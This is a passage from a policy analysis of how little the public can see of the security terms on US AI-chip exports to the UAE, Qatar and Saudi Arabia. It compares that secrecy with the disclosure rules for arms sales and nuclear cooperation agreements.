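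The approval of G42 and Core42 also expires on 6 April 2027. BIS explains that they must reapply if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by then, but it does not define the phrase. The binding text is stricter than the explanation. It ends the approval on that date unless BIS issues a further notice, and it does not mention American ownership. The deadline gives Washington some leverage over G42, but outsiders don't know what G42 must do to meet it.

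Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in Just Security that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions that applied to its earlier shipments, including limits on Chinese remote access. They add that the US government now has less visibility and legal authority to protect model weights in the Gulf, and that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments.

The text of the rule supports much of this. Future shipments to G42 need no licence, and the rule does not replace the old conditions with new ones. But the argument about remote access assumes that the old licences limited Chinese customers, which outsiders can't check. Those limits could also survive elsewhere, such as in an agreement between the two governments or a contract with an American supplier. The rule also leaves open whether chips delivered before July keep their old conditions.

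Core42 disputes the criticism. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called commentary on the decision "inaccurate". The company says the new status will strengthen security, which could be true if G42 keeps all its existing safeguards. Morgan Lewis reports that some UAE companies built compliance systems to meet the requirements of earlier approvals, and expects these to shape what Washington asks of others. However, the rule does not require G42 to keep its own safeguards.

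The November 2026 rule on remote access probably narrows the gap, because the July rule keeps use-based licence requirements in force for listed companies. If so, G42 would need a licence to supply Chinese companies with more than the November threshold, but it could still supply smaller amounts unless an unpublished term forbids it. Elizabeth Dent, a Gulf specialist at The Washington Institute, judged in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* that the November rules close important gaps but leave the Gulf exposed.

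### Strict terms and lax terms look alike

Expert descriptions of the July rule seem to conflict. Just Security wrote of "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology, while Morgan Lewis wrote that the rule "does not generally ease" exports of advanced chips to the UAE. Anyone can reconcile the two by reading the rule in the Federal Register. Just Security's description applies to G42 and the UAE government, while Morgan Lewis's applies to every company that isn't on the list.

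Outsiders cannot do the same for the November 2025 conditions. G42 announced at the time that its Regulated Technology Environment would govern the chips, and that the licensing "builds on a common operating picture". That phrase could mean that American partners would be able to watch the chips in use, or G42 may have used it loosely for a shared understanding. In March 2026, the State Department described a common operating picture as something G42 and its partners were still "exploring", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The licence would show whether Commerce required live monitoring when it approved the sale.

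If G42 is subject to strict terms, it has particular reason to want them published. Dent notes that the company publicly renounced its past links to China, but she argues that assurances are not enough and that someone independent must verify its operations, ownership and partnerships. G42 could point to demanding conditions it had met if those conditions were public, but when only a summary is published, it gets no more credit for strict terms than for weak ones.

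### Changes are hard to see without a starting point

Reuters reported the July change the same day (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*), and Senator Warren condemned it within hours. Both could do so because BIS had changed a public regulation, so it would be wrong to conclude that every change to these deals will be noticed.

Outsiders couldn't see how much had changed. The government gave up a great deal if G42's licence had banned all Chinese customers, but much less if it had only required a yearly list of customers. In March the American side had promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". Four months later, BIS gave listed companies access under a rule with no clause on demonstrating compliance. Officials may have dropped the requirement or moved it to another document.

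Changes to a licence are even harder to detect. BIS could let a buyer report annually instead of quarterly, and the amendment would be confidential under ECRA. There is no evidence that BIS has done this in the Gulf, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it had.

The bureau expects the July rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, across all kinds of goods, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950. It does not count the chance officials lose, without an application, to ask about the buyer and to add or tighten a condition.

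### How much silence reveals about breaches

How reassuring a government's silence about breaches should be depends on how often a breach would have become public. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer:

**P(breach, given silence) = p(1 − dq) ÷ (1 − pdq)**

Here *p* is the prior probability of a breach, *d* is the share of breaches that officials detect, and *q* is the share of detected breaches that become public. The formula assumes that there are no false reports of breaches.

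Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a breach is 20 per cent and officials detect half of all breaches.

| Share of detected breaches made public | Chance of a breach, given silence |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 19.2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 15.8 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 12.1 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 11.1 per cent |

If the figure is one in ten, a breach has only a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, so the absence of a public report barely changes the estimate. If it is nine in ten, the chance is 45 per cent, and the absence of a report lowers the estimate by about two-fifths.

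The formula multiplies the chance of detection by the chance of publication, so better inspection can't make up for secrecy. If officials caught every breach but published only one in ten, the public would still estimate about an 18 per cent chance that a buyer with no reported breach had committed one. False reports would make the lack of a report slightly less reassuring still, because some innocent buyers would be reported too.

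Nobody has measured *d* or *q* for the Gulf deals. Epoch AI's central guess was that reporters and authorities had detected about a quarter of chip smuggling. Using that figure for *dq* gives about 16 per cent. But smugglers hide their shipments, while a Gulf data centre has a known address, so the two cases may not be comparable.

Known cases suggest that publication can take a long time. The government took 17 months to disclose that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Justice Department was still investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met members of two House committees on 1 December 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Nvidia CEO faces US congress as chipmaker expands in Middle East* (2026). Congress had taken up the matter amid a scandal over Huang's relationship with Megaspeed's former head, an alleged Chinese spy.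 Huang said he didn't believe he had shared confidential information with her.

American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report based on unnamed sources and summarised by Middle East Eye. If the report is right, Microsoft announced its partnership with G42 while officials knew about the transfer and the public did not, so the lack of public allegations at the time was not evidence that G42 was safe. The alleged transfer came before the chip agreements and so broke none of their terms, but the case would show that officials can hold serious information about a buyer for three years before outsiders hear of it.

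### What other buyers can learn

Soliman supports the Gulf sales but, like some of their opponents, has argued for publishing the security requirements. He called the November 2025 wording a "vague mandate" and said publication would give chipmakers and data centre operators the certainty to invest, and would hold every trusted partner to the same standards on site security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries. The Washington Institute has also recommended that the government clarify the specific security requirements for chip exporters.

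The problem has grown since July. Morgan Lewis tells its clients to expect the UAE rule to be the template for other Gulf and strategic partners. A Saudi company that wants the same treatment as G42 can read the list and the deadline, but it can't read the conditions G42 met to get on the list or find out what would make it an American company. It can ask BIS, and a law firm with several clients in the region may have a good idea of what BIS wants. Having to get the information this way favours large companies that already have good lawyers and contacts in Washington.

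The evidence that vague requirements have delayed any deal is weak. Humain and Qatar reached agreements without public standards to follow. G42 waited about six months for its first chips, but Just Security attributes the slow pace of exports to disputes among American officials over issues including security and Emirati investment pledges. Clear requirements might have shortened those disputes, or only made them happen earlier.

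A lack of public standards also weakens the government's bargaining position. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek what the UAE got. If the UAE privately accepted strict conditions, American negotiators can't easily cite them when the next buyer asks for licence-free chips, and that buyer will see only the terms that favour the UAE.

### World Liberty Financial and the question of motive

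Democrats in Congress have suggested another reason for the UAE's treatment. In Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, the committee's minority staff make these allegations, largely from press reports:

- Four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, investors tied to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan agreed to pay half a billion dollars for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and chairs G42.
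- The Trump family's companies received at least $187 million up front, and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, at least $31 million.
- G42's chief executive and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board.
- MGX used a World Liberty stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a steady value, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.
- The administration then took at least ten actions that benefited the UAE, including the November 2025 chip approval.

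The staff write that these decisions "raise the possibility" of a "pay to play" scheme, which is weaker than alleging that one existed. *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (Warren, 2026) adds that Trump made $263 million in connection with the World Liberty deal and calls the July rule "corrupt".

One reply to the allegations, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), is that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that there are "no conflicts of interest". Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the President's family. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) found no evidence in the rule that the financial dealings had influenced Commerce.

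Another possible explanation is that the UAE had just helped the United States in a war. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the chips as thanks for that help. A government might well write the same lenient rule to reward a wartime ally as to reward an investor.

Another dispute concerns the advice officials received. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* cited three former officials and two other people in reporting that the administration ignored warnings from career staff at Commerce. In an August letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for any analysis of the risks. She also asked why the UAE had joined Country Group A:5 without belonging to any of the four international export control regimes. She said every other member belongs to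 at least one.

The text of the security terms could settle some of these disputes but not the central one.

| Claim | Could the text of the terms settle it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The July rule ended limits on Chinese remote access | Largely, if Commerce published the November 2025 licence conditions | Any side agreement or contract that keeps the limits |
| The UAE made no new security commitments | Yes, for written commitments | A record of any oral promises |
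| The UAE got easier terms than its neighbours | Yes, by comparison with the Saudi and Qatari terms | None for the difference itself; internal records for the reason |
| Officials overruled staff warnings | No | The warnings and the records of the review |
| The Trump and Witkoff families received the reported sums | No | Company records and financial disclosures |
| The investment influenced export policy | No | Messages, meeting records and testimony |

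The terms would still be indirect evidence about whether the UAE bought lenient treatment. Strict conditions on G42 would make that less plausible, while weak conditions would fit the allegation but could also be explained by wartime gratitude or poor negotiating. With the terms unpublished, an administration that had bargained hard could not easily show it.

### Whether officials can enforce the terms without the public

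Enforcement may not depend on public scrutiny. BIS wrote the licence conditions and the buyer has read them, so a threat to cut off chips can deter the buyer whether or not the public knows the details. Officials also learn more than outsiders. In the example above, an official who has detected no breach can lower the estimate from 20 to 11 per cent, even if the government never publishes breaches. BIS has its officer in the UAE, and the two governments agreed in March to "deepen technical exchanges" on how they carry out export controls. The leaders of the relevant committees can demand licence records under ECRA.

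The Megaspeed case gives this argument some support. Private oversight interrupted the supply, since the inspection and Nvidia's cut-off both happened while the public knew nothing. It is less reassuring that Commerce later paused its inquiry and outsiders learned of the pause from the press.

Legislators seem to know less than the argument requires. On 19 August 2026, Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks wrote to Lutnick asking for the text of any agreement or memorandum with the UAE on export controls or diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). BIS had described the AI framework of May 2025 as "signed", so some text presumably exists. Meeks, as a ranking member, is one of the few people in Congress with a right to such records, and he probably did not have the text when he asked for it.

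The two also asked whether the Departments of State, Energy and Defense had approved the change, and what the UAE had done to stop being a diversion risk. Kamlager-Dove had earlier asked Kessler at a hearing whether Lutnick had discussed the UAE's export restrictions with World Liberty or the Trump family. According to the letter, Kessler did not answer for Lutnick.

The case for private oversight is strongest when the buyer breaks the terms, because officials then have good reason to act on what they know. It is much weaker when senior officials relax the terms themselves. If Politico's sources are right, the staff who understood the risks of the UAE decision objected and were overruled, and ECRA barred them from telling the public which licence conditions the government was giving up.

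## Comparison with arms sales

On 17 September 2026 the State Department approved a possible sale of F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia. The department listed 48 aircraft and 49 engines, at an estimated $24.3 billion, according to Defense News' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Commerce put the Qatar chip deal at "tens of billions" without naming a chip model. The two sales raise similar security concerns. The Irish Times' *Trump administration approves $24bn sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that American intelligence officers are worried about Chinese espionage around the Saudi jets. The aircraft and engine counts don't show how Saudi Arabia would protect the jets from spies.

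The figures differ because of the law. The Arms Export Control Act requires the executive branch to tell Congress about a large arms sale before it goes ahead, and most of what Congress receives must also be published.

### What Congress receives before a sale

American arms reach foreign buyers in two main ways. In a foreign military sale, the US government sells to another government under section 36(b) of the Arms Export Control Act. In a direct commercial sale, an American company sells under a State Department licence, and section 36(c) applies. A chip export more closely resembles a direct commercial sale.

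Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) gives the values at which the President must notify Congress:

| Buyer | Major defence equipment | Other arms and services | Construction (government sales only) | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand | $25 million | $100 million | $300 million | 15 days |
| Everyone else, including the Gulf states | $14 million | $50 million | $200 million | 30 days |

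Commercial sales of certain firearms have a lower threshold of $1 million.

A formal notice under section 36(b) must identify the buyer, the value, the number and description of the items, and the part of the US government making the sale. It must also cover any fees paid to win the deal, any offset agreement (a promise by the seller to buy goods from the buyer's country), and the sensitivity of the technology, with a justification for selling it anyway. A commercial notice covers only the country, the value, a description of the items and any offset agreement.

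Under the U.S. Code's *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports*, the executive branch may classify the value, the quantity and the details in the description of what is being sold in a government sale only if publishing them would be "clearly detrimental to the security of the United States". It must also describe the damage it expects. It may classify the item on sensitive technology "if necessary", but the law provides no way to classify the buyer's name. By contrast, the confidentiality clause in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) does not require the government to show that disclosure would cause harm.

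Either foreign affairs committee can ask for a further statement on a government sale, covering up to sixteen subjects. These include how the buyer intends to use the weapons, the delivery dates and the effect on the regional military balance, but not how the buyer will guard what it receives.

An arms sale goes ahead unless Congress blocks it with a joint resolution of disapproval. Defense News writes that the F-35 sale "still needs congressional approval", which is a common but slightly inaccurate description. Congress has never blocked a sale this way. It came close in 2019, when both houses passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

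Congress has more influence before the formal notice of an arms sale. The State Department shows the planned sale to the two foreign affairs committees in confidence 20 to 40 days before that notice, and generally won't proceed while a member has a hold on it. So legislators do much of their bargaining over arms sales in private too.

The President can also skip the review by declaring an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service, Secretary of State Marco Rubio did this in March 2026 for sales to Israel, the UAE, Jordan and Kuwait. A Senate record reproduced by congress.wiki (2026) shows another emergency declaration in May, covering Bahrain, Israel, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE. An emergency removes only the waiting period, so the President still has to send the notice with a detailed justification for the urgency, and the unclassified text still has to be published. As a result,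 the public can learn more about an emergency wartime sale of missiles to the UAE than about a peacetime sale of chips.

### One notice, for missiles to Saudi Arabia

A Federal Register notice (2026) on the sale of AIM-120C-8 air-to-air missiles to Saudi Arabia is typical of notices for Gulf buyers. In May 2025, the government announced the sale of 1,000 missiles and spare guidance sections for an estimated $3.5 billion. The notice lists RTX in Tucson, Arizona, as the main contractor. The US government knew of no offset agreement, expected to send no extra staff to Saudi Arabia, and saw no harm to its own military readiness.

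An annex called "Sensitivity of Technology" covers security and opens by describing the missile. These annexes usually then state the equipment's highest classification and warn that an adversary who obtained it could develop countermeasures. They then record a finding, worded nearly the same in each sale, that the buyer can protect the technology to substantially the same degree as the US government.

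The finding that Saudi Arabia meets the American standard is a bit more specific than "rigorous" because it names a benchmark. But readers can't test it, because they can't learn which guards, locks, inventories or inspections persuaded officials. The Qatar release has the same problem. Those requirements for Saudi Arabia are in the Letter of Offer and Acceptance, the contract between the two governments, which the Act does not require anyone to publish.

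Some of the analysis is classified. The cover letter for a $100 million Saudi purchase through the US Navy, reprinted in the Federal Register (2026), lists four enclosures. Three are public, and the fourth, on the regional balance, is classified and was sent separately.

That letter is dated 20 March 2025, and the Federal Register printed it ten months later, on 16 January 2026. Commercial notices can also be slow. The State Department sent one to Congress on 2 July 2025, and it appeared in the Federal Register (2026) the following February, although the law requires publication "in a timely manner". The delay matters less for government sales because a press release normally comes out when Congress gets the notice. For example, the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which handles these sales, announced 730 Patriot missiles at $9.0 billion in *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026),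 released on 30 January 2026.

The Act also makes officials disclose some later changes. If they upgrade the technology in a notified sale, they must report the upgrade to the committees at least 45 days before delivery. This requirement lasts for ten years after the original notice, and large upgrades need a new notice. The reporting can be precise. One notice published on govinfo, the government's document site, adds $71 million of major equipment to an earlier Saudi sale because the first notice had not listed those items, and it revises the equipment total to $1.34 billion. A comparable change to a chip licence would be confidential.

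### When Congress got the security terms

There is one good precedent for publishing security terms in a Gulf arms sale. In 1981 President Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia AWACS aircraft, which carry a large radar for tracking other aircraft. The House objected, and the Senate allowed the sale only after Reagan made written commitments. Congress later passed a law requiring the President to certify, before delivery, that the commitments had been met.

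The commitments dealt with much the same problems as a chip agreement. Reagan promised that the two governments would agree on a detailed plan for protecting the equipment, that citizens of other countries would not work with it unless both governments consented, and that the aircraft would fly only inside Saudi airspace unless both governments agreed otherwise. Congress and the public could read these promises, but the detailed security plan stayed confidential. The promise on foreign personnel was specific enough that a single photograph or witness could have shown a breach.

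But Reagan published the terms because he was about to lose a vote, and nothing in the ordinary notice process had produced them. A more recent fighter sale shows what happens without that pressure. In November 2020 the Congressional Record (2020) printed a notice of up to 50 F-35s and 54 engines for the UAE, and the Senate declined to take up a resolution against the sale. Talks stalled in December 2021 over American conditions, which reportedly included limits on the UAE's use of Huawei equipment. Outsiders learned about the conditions that mattered most from officials talking to the press, a year after the notice had listed the number of engines.

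### Section 38(e) and the rule for chips

Notices cover only large sales. For everything else that the State Department licenses, the main rule on disclosure is section 38(e) of the Act. It applies ECRA's confidentiality system by giving the President the powers in the same subsection that keeps chip licences secret, and then adds an exception.

The exception in the U.S. Code covers "the names of the countries and the types and quantities of defense articles" for which the government issues licences. This information "shall not be withheld from public disclosure" unless the President determines that releasing it "would be contrary to the national interest". A separate sentence bars the government from using the subsection to withhold information from Congress.

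Arms and chips therefore have the same starting rule but opposite defaults for these basic facts. The government can publish the number of chips licensed for Qatar only if the Secretary of Commerce decides that publication serves the national interest, but it can withhold the number of missiles only if an official decides that publication would damage that interest. In practice, the Assistant Secretary of State for Political-Military Affairs makes the decision on missiles, according to eCFR's *Disclosure of information*, the State Department's rule on the subject. The rule also contains two standing decisions to share other licence information, but only with foreign governments and other US agencies.

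| | Arms licences, section 38(e) | AI chip licences, ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| Country, type and quantity | Public, unless officials find that release would harm the national interest | Confidential, unless the Secretary finds that release would serve it |
| Exporter, end user and price | Confidential under this clause | Confidential |
| Licence conditions | Confidential | Confidential |
| Refused and pending applications | Confidential, as the exception covers only licences issued | Confidential |
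| Access for Congress | The clause cannot justify withholding | The clause cannot justify withholding |

If the same exception had applied to chips, part of the November 2026 release on China would have been unnecessary, because the country, the chip types and the total number approved would normally have been public already. The House Foreign Affairs Committee would still have had to vote to publish the buyers' names and the risk ratings.

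Congress gets the names of some arms buyers from a quarterly report. It lists commercially licensed major equipment worth $1 million or more, with the price and the final user's name and address. The main part of the report must be unclassified, but the Act requires publication in the Federal Register only for the notices.

The same report comes closest of anything in the Act to disclosing security terms. When a foreign country builds American-designed weapons under an agreement, the President must describe any restrictions on passing them to third parties. If the agreement doesn't let American officials verify how many weapons the country builds and where they go, the report must explain what other controls exist. The President can put all this in a classified addendum, but officials must still tell Congress when a deal lacks inspection rights. No law clearly requires them to do the same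 for chip deals.

Sales below the notification thresholds are a weakness of the whole system. A State Department inspector general found more than 4,211 such transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE between 2017 and 2020, worth about $11 billion, according to the Stimson Center, a think tank. That averages $2.6 million each. More sales may escape notification in future. The Arms Control Association's *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight* reports that a House committee voted 27 to 23 for a bill to raise the $14 million threshold to $30 million and the $25 million threshold to $105 million. The lower thresholds were still law in November 2026.

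### Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry

Two programmes check that exported arms are where they should be. The State Department runs Blue Lantern for commercial sales. Its licensing office selects cases, and embassy staff contact or visit the companies and agencies on the licence, before or after the goods ship. The Defense Department runs Golden Sentry for government sales, mostly through military officers posted to embassies. Most weapons get routine checks during the officers' other visits. For the most sensitive items, including night-vision devices and the AIM-120 missiles in the Saudi notice, the officers account for each item by serial number and inspect the storage site against a checklist.

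In recent years the State Department has completed a few hundred Blue Lantern checks a year, against tens of thousands of licence applications, and has found roughly a fifth to a third of the checks unfavourable. That share does not show how often American arms exports are diverted, because the department picks cases that already look suspicious, and a result can be unfavourable because a company failed to answer questions or the licence left out a middleman. The department publishes a yearly report with the number of checks, the results by region and the main reasons for unfavourable ones, but not the names of the companies. Less information is public about Golden Sentry's results.

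Auditors have filled in some of the rest:

- In November 2011 GAO reported on monitoring in the Gulf. Defense officials there did not consistently document how they had verified that buyers met the physical security requirements. The two departments also monitored similar night-vision devices differently, depending on which route the sale had taken.
- In November 2022, after reports that Guatemalan authorities had misused donated American vehicles, GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance that equipment is used only for its intended purpose.
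- In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials were behind on the required inventories for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in sensitive equipment sent to Ukraine, or 59 per cent by value.

The Ukraine figure partly reflects the war, since officers could hardly count missiles at the front. The 2011 finding is more relevant to chips because it concerns peacetime monitoring of Gulf buyers. The weak point there was the record of physical security. If an inspector writes "compliant" without noting what he checked, his government has little evidence that the buyer met the security terms.

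All three findings are public, and none contains details about a particular storage site that would help a thief. ECRA's limits on what GAO may disclose seem to apply to arms licences too, since section 38(e) incorporates the subsection that contains them. GAO has still published general findings about Blue Lantern, and it could presumably do the same for BIS's monitoring of data centres.

### Reporting to other countries

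Governments also exchange reports on arms transfers. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, member states submit a yearly report on their exports and imports of major weapons. They can leave out commercially sensitive or national security information, and they can restrict the whole report to other members. The share of reports restricted this way rose from a few per cent in the first round, covering 2015, to about a third by the early 2020s. The United States signed the treaty without ratifying it and announced in 2019 that it would not become a party. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE are not parties either, so the treaty provides no information about American sales to the Gulf.

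Since the early 1990s, governments have voluntarily reported their imports and exports of seven categories of heavy weapons, such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships, to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. More than 100 governments reported each year around 2000, but participation has since fallen by about half or more.

Neither system covers security terms. The Register is a useful model because the exporter and the importer both report the same transfer, so an outsider can compare the two numbers. Bloomberg found the gap in Megaspeed's chips by a similar comparison, but it had to assemble the figures itself. Both systems have declined, which is a reason for caution about relying on voluntary reports about chips, or on reports that each government can mark private.

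### What carries over to chips

Arms sale disclosures cover the buyer, quantity and value well, but Commerce already publishes some of that for the Gulf, and the disclosures include little of what it leaves out. If the law had treated the Qatar deal exactly like a missile sale, the public would probably have received a chip model, a firmer price and a paragraph asserting that Qatar can protect the technology. The disclosure would not have explained what "requirements on remote access" means.

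Several features of the arms sales rules would still be worth copying. The thresholds would work, since the big chip deals are far above them. If Qatar's 300,000 chips are worth at least $20 billion, each costs at least about $67,000, including any equipment in the price, and a $50 million threshold would cover any order of about 750 or more. The rule on upgrades fits the Qatar deal especially well, because officials would have to report increases in capability before delivery, and Congress would learn when the buyers had moved to more powerful models. The narrow test for classification would also suit chip deals, because officials would have to explain what damage they fear from publishing a particular fact.

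Notifying Congress would not be new to Commerce either. It already licenses some military equipment that moved off the State Department's list, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Arms Export Control Act still requires notice to Congress for major items in this group. Commerce must also notify Congress before it issues certain licences for semi-automatic firearms worth $4 million or more. Various bills would extend similar requirements to AI chips.

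The analogy is weakest on remote access. Arms law mostly controls who holds a weapon. A buyer needs American consent to pass a missile to a third party, and an inspector can check serial numbers to see whether it is still there. This works because, in most cases, someone has to obtain a missile before using it. But a data centre in Doha could rent all its chips to a Chinese company without moving any of them, and a Golden Sentry inspector would still find every chip in place and the building secure.

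The 2022 GAO recommendation shows that arms sales have a milder form of the problem, since the Guatemalan vehicles were held by the intended recipient but used for the wrong purpose. People can see a vehicle on a street, but evidence of how a chip is used is in the operator's logs and customer contracts, which embassy staff would have no reason to examine in an arms inspection. A monitoring programme for chips could copy Golden Sentry's inventories to deal with diversion, but to deal with remote access it would need to check those logs and contracts regularly and publish a count of the results.

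## Comparison with nuclear trade and inspection treaties

Saudi Arabia wants both nuclear reactors and AI chips from the United States. The Commerce Department has publicly described the terms for chips going to Humain as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The public terms for the nuclear work require inspectors to give 24 hours' notice before entering a site, or two hours' notice if they are already there, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

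Most of the difference in disclosure between nuclear and AI export agreements comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which requires the President to send Congress the text of a nuclear agreement before it takes effect. Governments also publish the rules of inspection treaties but keep most of the inspectors' findings confidential.

### What a nuclear cooperation agreement must contain

American companies can't export reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel until the United States has an agreement with the buyer's government under section 123 of the Act. In a "123 agreement" with any country outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the law requires nine conditions, which Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, describe for Congress:

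- Safeguards on the exported material and equipment last for ever.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, applies safeguards to all the buyer's nuclear material.
- The buyer uses nothing it receives for explosives or any other military purpose.
- The United States can demand everything back if the buyer tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement.
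- The buyer passes nothing on without American consent.
- The buyer keeps the material physically secure.
- The buyer gets American approval before it enriches or reprocesses the material.
- The buyer gets American approval before it stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium from the deal.
- The same conditions apply to anything the buyer builds with sensitive technology from the deal.

Several of these subjects, including physical security, resale and military use, also come up in chip deals. Congress put the nuclear conditions in a public statute, so outsiders know the minimum before negotiations start, but no statute sets a minimum for chip agreements. The nuclear condition on physical security is almost as brief as the Qatar release. However, 123 agreements usually refer to the IAEA's published recommendations on guarding nuclear material, which outsiders can read without seeing the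 plans of any building.

The President can exempt an agreement from a condition, but an exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a resolution approving it. An ordinary agreement takes effect unless a congressional resolution against it becomes law.

Congress receives the agreement's text along with an unclassified Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, in which the State Department explains how the agreement meets the nine conditions. The department also prepares a classified annex in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. Arms sale notices, by comparison, usually give the public a finding that the buyer can protect the technology, without explaining the reasons for it.

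Congress has 90 days for its review, 30 for consultation with the two foreign affairs committees and then 60 more. The President can veto a resolution of disapproval, as with arms sales, but the review still affects disclosure because the executive branch must send the text to Congress before the agreement takes effect. Under the Case-Zablocki Act, the State Department can wait until 120 days after the agreement takes effect to publish it.

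Many later changes also become public. If a buyer wants to reprocess American fuel, for example, the two governments need a "subsequent arrangement", and the Secretary of Energy must publish notice of it in the Federal Register at least 15 days before it takes effect. Kerr and Nikitin describe one signed with India in July 2010, which covers how American officials can inspect and learn about physical protection at two new reprocessing plants.

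### The US–Saudi agreement of 2026

Before the signing, the State Department would tell reporters only that the draft contained all the terms the law requires, according to The Jerusalem Post. Even this was more informative than the word "rigorous", because anyone could look up those terms.

The two energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026, together with a separate agreement on inspections. For the next month, the main official account was a press release, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). In it the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, said that the agreements "uphold the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". The release did not mention the two most disputed subjects:

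- **Enrichment** raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Most reactors need less than 5 per cent, but the same machines can go on to produce material for a bomb.
- **The Additional Protocol** is an optional addition to a country's IAEA safeguards. It gives inspectors much better means of looking for nuclear work that the country hasn't declared.

President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. Winkie, Cohen and Jaramillo report in *Trump admin sends Saudi nuclear deal that includes enrichment pathway to Congress* that the text was classified at first, which sources called "unprecedented" for a 123 agreement. But by 1 September the Arms Control Association had read the agreement, the inspection agreement, the unclassified assessment and a memorandum from the two responsible secretaries. The classified assessment and two side letters remained secret.

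The published text allows a route to enrichment. The two countries will first carry out a two-year joint study. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium up to 5 per cent, and up to 20 per cent after a second study. Wright had said in November 2025 that there was "no enrichment" in the deal, though the Arms Control Association noted that he may have meant an earlier joint declaration.

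The text also does not require the Additional Protocol. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey, lawmakers attribute the Saudi position to concerns about sovereignty. U.S. Section 123 agreements cover 51 countries that have the protocol in force and only two that do not, according to *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

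The published terms, together with the Atomic Energy Act, cover all six elements of a testable term:

| Element | US–Saudi nuclear terms |
|---|---|
| Who must comply | Saudi Arabia |
| What the terms cover | Material and equipment from the deal; "covered sites" where the joint nuclear work takes place |
| Threshold | Enrichment to 5 per cent, or 20 per cent after a second study |
| Who checks, and how often | The IAEA, which decides the frequency but must keep visits to the minimum it needs |
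| What the buyer must report | Sites, buildings, imports and a ten-year plan, within 180 days and then yearly |
| What happens after a breach | American exports stop after a material violation, unless the President waives this |

Testable terms can still be weak. The inspection agreement doesn't appear to let the IAEA demand entry to undeclared sites, where a secret weapons programme would most likely be. Having the text allowed the Arms Control Association and FDD to find this gap, and both object strongly to it.

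### What the text settled and what the side letters hide

Richard Nephew, a former American official who worked on the Iran talks, analysed the Saudi deal twice. In July, when he had only press reports, he thought Congress should probably seek amendments. In his second analysis, *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (Nephew, 2026), he found several terms that reduced his concern. The joint study must consider proliferation risk as well as economics, and it also covers conversion, the step before enrichment. American consent is required throughout. He still worried about Saudi cheating and the precedent, and he suspected that the administration might have let expectations fall so that the real text would look good.

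FDD read the same text and wanted Congress to oppose it. FDD and Nephew also disagree about the "black box" plant described in press reports, in which Saudi staff would have no access to the enrichment technology. FDD found no such terms in the agreement. Nephew argues that the ban on transferring "restricted data", a legal category that covers the production of nuclear material, has the same effect, because it would be illegal to tell the Saudis how the machines work. Outside lawyers can judge this dispute by reading the clause, but they could not do the same when Just Security and Core42 disagreed about the safeguards on chips in the UAE, because the licence was not public.

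The unpublished side letters limit this disclosure. An administration official described them to CNN as "commercially or otherwise sensitive". One reportedly gives American suppliers a preferred position. The Arms Control Association thinks the letters may also contain details of the black box and of a reported ten-year wait before Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium without American help. If so, the public can't read two of the most important terms on enrichment.

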